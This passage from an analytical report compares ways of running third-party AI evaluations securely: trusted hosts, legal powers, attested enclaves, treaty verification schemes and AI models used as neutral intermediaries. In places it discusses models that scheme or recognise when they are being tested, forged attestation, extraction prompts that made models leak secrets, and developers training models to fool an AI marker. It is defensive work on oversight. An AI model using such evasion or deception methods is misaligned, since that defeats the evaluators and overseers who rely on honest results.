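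Outsiders are the hardest to satisfy. A foreign government, for example, might distrust a host that both the developer and the institute accept. Attestation has an advantage here because anyone with the signed report and the source code can check them. Most readers can't do this themselves and have to rely on experts, but they can choose their own expert if the attestation report is public. With a trusted host, only the host knows what it ran. A second body could repeat the test, but readers would then have to trust that body.

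### Whether attestation could replace the trusted host

The opposite claim, that good enough hardware makes a trusted host unnecessary, also depends on several premises. The first is that the hardware can resist attacks by anyone with physical access to it. Current server enclaves can't do this reliably, since researchers have forged attestation reports with equipment costing less than $1,000.

The usual response to the risk of physical attacks is to keep the machine in a guarded building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence that an attested program is running inside a trusted facility. This is sensible, but whoever runs the facility is then a trusted host with a smaller job. That operator has to prevent physical tampering with the machines, but never needs to handle the questions or weights in readable form. It could read them only by mounting a deliberate attack, whereas an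 ordinary host could just open a file.

Both sides also have to trust the chip makers. Rival states often can't, but commercial parties usually can, because a chip maker takes no part in the evaluation and would lose customers if it cheated.

The approved software must also do only what the parties agreed. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* points out that a standard confidential machine hides its work from the host but is built on the assumption that everything inside it is mutually trusted. That assumption is false in an evaluation, where the developer's code and the institute's code run in the same machine. The paper proposes a design that isolates components and lets data pass only through declared channels. The Gemini pilot used approved lists of functions for a similar purpose, but they did not cover all of Google's code, a gap that better engineering could close.

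No engineering can guarantee that the agreed test is the right one. An enclave runs what the parties approved, however little that is.

### The five guarantees compared

The table assumes that the developer is the operator in operator-run access, and that everyone involved is reasonably competent.

| Guarantee | Operator-run access | Trusted host | Legal powers | Attested enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
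| Weight secrecy | Strong, because no new copy exists | As good as the host's security and honesty | Depends on where inspectors work | Strong against ordinary staff, weaker against physical attack |
| Test secrecy | A promise | Strong against the developer, but the host can read the tests | An order not to keep logs, which is hard to police | Strong if the parties can check all the code and the developer can't reach the machine |
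| Model identity | The developer's word | Good if the host also serves customers, otherwise weak | Good if inspectors can reach the deployed weights | Shows which file ran, but not which file customers get |
| Faithful execution | The developer's word | The host's word, unless another body repeats the test | Inspectors can run the test and penalise false answers | Strongest, except for any marking done outside |
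| Adequate scope | Whatever the developer allows | Whatever the parties agree | Strongest, within the limits of the law | Whatever the approved software allows |

Giving outsiders only API access protects weight secrecy best, even without technical proof, because the developer sends its weights nowhere new. A copy of the weights is safer in an enclave than outside one, so enclaves make developers more willing to accept arrangements that also protect the tests.

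A trusted host can establish model identity better than an enclave can. If a cloud platform serves the same weights to the institute and to paying customers, the institute is testing the deployed model. An enclave can hold a validly attested file that no customer uses, so somebody has to compare the file's hash with the hash of the weights served to customers.

Evaluators can also compare models without seeing the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical signatures, which would help confirm that the audited and deployed models match. Suppose an institute sends 400 borderline prompts to each model, and the audited model refuses 10 percent while the deployed one refuses 20 percent. The standard error of the difference is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points is strong evidence that the models differ. Matching refusal rates would be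 weaker evidence that the models are the same, because two models can agree on these prompts and differ on others.

How well a trusted host can replace attestation for faithful execution depends largely on how the answers are marked. If people have to judge long written answers, the enclave's guarantee ends when the answers leave it. A trusted host could employ the markers itself and keep the developer and the institute away from them. Readers would then have less proof of how the model produced its answers, but more reason to think the marking was impartial.

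### Why hardware cannot supply adequate scope

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether a company's internal safeguards are sufficient. An enclave would not help much, because those safeguards include staff and procedures, which cannot be put inside one.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. It calls for outsiders to examine intermediate versions, the rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A developer could put its saved versions in an enclave, but the attestation wouldn't show whether the developer had left out the one that behaved worst.

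Brundage and colleagues call a related problem "portfolio blindness". A company may run many models, including versions customised for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the main product is well controlled but miss a more dangerous system elsewhere in the company.

Only negotiation or law can widen what the evaluator sees. The Illinois law requires a yearly independent audit, but only of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes it. An auditor might find full compliance without testing a model for dangerous abilities. The European Commission's powers go further, though perhaps not as far as unreleased models.

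An evaluator without legal powers still has some leverage. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as auditing standards in other fields allow. Refusing then hurts the company, provided that customers, insurers or regulators act on the auditor's report.

### A secret benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. Leaks are common. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and others (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they tested. But a leak of ordinary questions does limited damage, since the institute can write new ones.

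The size of that damage limits what an enclave is worth. If replacing the questions would cost €300,000 and a reputable host has a 2 percent chance of leaking them, the expected loss is €6,000. An enclave that removed the whole risk would be worth having only if it added less than that to the cost, and €6,000 would buy a few days of an engineer's or lawyer's time. The code review and legal agreements in the enclave trials suggest that an enclave would often cost more.

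A host can therefore replace attestation for most secret benchmarks. For a model already on sale, a cloud account with no data retention is probably enough. An enclave is easier to justify when a benchmark is so widely used that a leak would distort many companies' scores, or when the parties can reuse the same approved software for dozens of tests.

### A classified biology test

If the institute drew its pathogen questions from intelligence reports, keeping the test secret would matter most. A leak could reveal the government's sources or help someone make a weapon, and replacing the questions would not undo that harm.

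The best way to keep test questions secret from the developer is to use a state host in a building already cleared for the material, and this protects the questions better than today's enclaves do. An enclave in the developer's data centre is a poor choice because the developer controls the building and could attack the hardware. Legal powers don't keep the questions secret either, since a fine comes after the developer has read them.

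The developer then carries most of the remaining risk. It could insist that its weights stay in an enclave inside the government's building, which would stop individual employees from casually copying them. A government determined to extract the weights might still succeed, so a developer that distrusts the government should not rely on the hardware.

The developer also can't check how the answers were graded if it isn't allowed to see the questions. A second cleared laboratory could repeat the test, and the institute could publish the hash of the tested weights without revealing anything classified. Foreign governments would still have little reason to accept the result unless they trusted at least one of the laboratories.

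### Months of open-ended interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out why it behaves as it does. They rarely know in advance what they will need to examine. Their work matters more as models learn to recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to counter this awareness, including when it doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning.

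Enclaves that run only approved code are poorly suited to this work. In the 2024 trial with GPT-2, people spent about 27 minutes preparing and approving one evaluation. At that rate, 20 new experiments a day would take nine hours to prepare and approve. The parties could instead approve a set of standard operations once. The design that McCann-Sayles and Verma describe lets researchers record activations, steer them, compute gradients, and study which of the model's specialised parts handle each input. Researchers could use these operations freely but would need new approval for any other method.

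The slowdown from confidential computing is tolerable. On GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters running on eight GPUs, it added 6.7 percent to the running time of an ordinary test and 33.4 percent with an interpretability tool attached. At the higher figure, a three-hour experiment would take about four hours.

Controlling what leaves the enclave is harder. For example, if a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, its activations fill 2 megabytes per token. A daily limit of 100 megabytes would let researchers take out the activations for only 50 tokens, so they would have to do nearly all their analysis inside.

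Working inside the company with an employee's access will probably suit these researchers better. They can follow up surprising results, and the weights stay where they are. The developer can watch their work, but this matters less than it would for a fixed test because there is no answer key to keep secret. The larger dangers are that the developer ends their access or blocks publication, and a contract or law can address both.

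### An agreement between rival states

Rival states may have no host or chip maker that they both trust. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable to rely only on hardware vendors based in one country. Inspecting the factories wouldn't remove the problem, because everyone else would then have to trust the inspectors.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, recommends giving up the search for such hardware. Each state would trust only its own devices, and the system would work as follows:

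1. Optical splitters copy the light in the cables that leave a group of AI servers. They contain no electronics, so both states can inspect them.
2. Simple devices compute hashes of the traffic. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and the inspected state stores the data.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random. The inspected state has to enter the matching data into a sealed checking system in its own facility.
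4. Processors that belong to the two sides check each other's results, and the system releases only an answer in an agreed format.

If 1 percent of the recorded traffic came from forbidden work, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of including some of it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to escape every check, so even sparse sampling could deter it. But a check that samples forbidden work must also detect it, and equipment sometimes fails even when nobody is cheating. The draft therefore proposes that the states agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

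Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a gateway for such a system that removes any signals hidden in the timing or headers of messages. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe another division of control, in which the inspecting state supplies and secures a computing cluster while the inspected state supervises its use and what leaves it.

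Neither a trusted host nor today's commercial attestation is enough in this case. These designs instead use duplicate equipment, guards and random checks. They work only at sites the inspectors know about, so they would miss a secret data centre.

### Where auditors may need hardware proof

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. They published these forecasts in January 2026 and called the cost estimates very uncertain:

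| Level | Typical audit | What it could still miss | Forecast date | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | API tests of one system over several weeks | Any deliberate concealment | Already possible | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box tests, internal documents and interviews over months | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models over several years | Compromised monitoring equipment or chip supply chains | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
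| AAL-4 | Continuous checks and surprise inspections | Completely new ways to evade checks | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Hardware attestation becomes part of the audit method only at AAL-4, where auditors assume that the company may be actively deceiving them. AAL-3 already calls for cryptographic records of how the company used its computers. For less demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues mention enclaves as one of several ways to protect secrets, alongside company laptops and supervised work on the premises. This division seems right, because an auditor who is willing to accept some of the company's statements can often accept an institution's word about the machine as well.

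The forecast for AAL-2 looks slightly early. METR's researchers at Anthropic now have deep enough access in many respects, but that arrangement was less than two months old in early December 2026, and an AAL-2 audit takes months. AAL-3 is unlikely to arrive in early 2027. It requires multi-year audits of all the company's activities, an oversight body that sees unredacted reports, and payment from someone other than the audited company. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers only Anthropic, which can end it.

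The date for AAL-4, which depended on large investments starting soon, also looks optimistic. Researchers have since forged reports from current Intel enclaves with $159 of parts. AAL-4 also includes destructive tests of sample chips for tampering, which would need skills and equipment that ordinary AI evaluators don't have. There is less evidence about the costs. For example, AVERI took no payment for its work on the Gemini pilot, so that evaluation gives no market price.

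### Combining hosts and enclaves

Using several hosts can reduce one risk and raise another. Suppose that each host has an independent 2 percent chance of being dishonest, and that a dishonest host could break an enclave one time in ten:

| Design | Chance that hosts could steal the weights | Chance that hosts could falsify the result |
|---|---|---|
| One host | 2% | 2% |
| Two hosts with full copies, which compare results | About 4% | 0.04% |
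| Two hosts with one share of the weights each | 0.04% | About 4% |
| One host that runs an enclave | 0.2% | 0.2% |

If each host has a full copy of the weights, either could steal them, but both would have to cheat to agree on a false score. If the weights are split between the hosts, a thief needs both shares, but in the simpler forms of multi-party computation either host could corrupt the answer. An enclave reduces both risks, because a dishonest host would also have to be able to break it. These numbers are invented, and the real risks may not be independent. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* warns that two machines in one cloud provider's data centre don't provide distributed trust, because one malicious employee could see the memory of both.

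Housing the enclave in a neutral building keeps both the developer and the institute away from the machine, and the building's operator can't simply read what is inside the enclave.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, to persuade as many developers as possible to take part. It proposes a small pilot facility, which would be a good test of whether a neutral operator can satisfy both sides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that organisations have built.

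### An AI model as the third party

Some tasks need judgement that simple code can't supply. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that an AI model could exercise that judgement in place of a human intermediary. In their example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely, and the business wants to protect its trade secrets. They agree on a model, a prompt and two permitted answers, "yes" and "no". The model reads the company's code and database inside a closed environment, gives its answer and keeps no memory of what it read.

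The environment must prevent the model from storing information or sending it elsewhere, and both sides must be able to verify the model, the prompt and the limits on its answers. If they use an enclave for this, the model and its software must in practice be open, because otherwise outsiders can't fully check the attestation.

A yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit of information. At that rate, copying a terabyte of weights would take 8 trillion questions. But a 128-bit password could leak in 128 questions, so the parties would also need to control which questions they allow.

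An enclave does not stop a model from revealing secrets in longer answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on tasks such as answering questions about a private document. The undefended models leaked secrets in 49 to 100 percent of cases when given prompts designed to extract them. They then trained the models to resist such prompts and added a monitor that checked each answer and rewrote suspicious ones. Leakage fell to between 0 and 4 percent, and the models' accuracy on general tests dropped by at most 5.3 percentage points.

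These are good results for a casual user, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Duddu and He offer experimental evidence but no mathematical proof of secrecy, and they leave out attacks that exploit side effects of the hardware.

Shumailov and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a simple colouring puzzle, it was right only 35 percent of the time. That model is old and was small even when it was new, so the result is weak evidence about current models. A more lasting problem is that anyone can practise attacks on an open model in private before using them.

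In an evaluation, an open model could mark free-text answers inside the enclave, so that neither the developer nor the institute would have to trust the other's marking. It could also check the developer's hidden code for anything that might copy the questions, which would partly address the problem of unchecked functions in the Gemini pilot. But a developer that knew which model was marking could train its own model to write answers that fool the marker. The institute could have people re-mark a random sample, though they would need permission to see the answers.

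Somebody also has to run the machine. Shumailov and colleagues say there is no established standard for who should do this, and they suggest a neutral host that all participants trust as one option.
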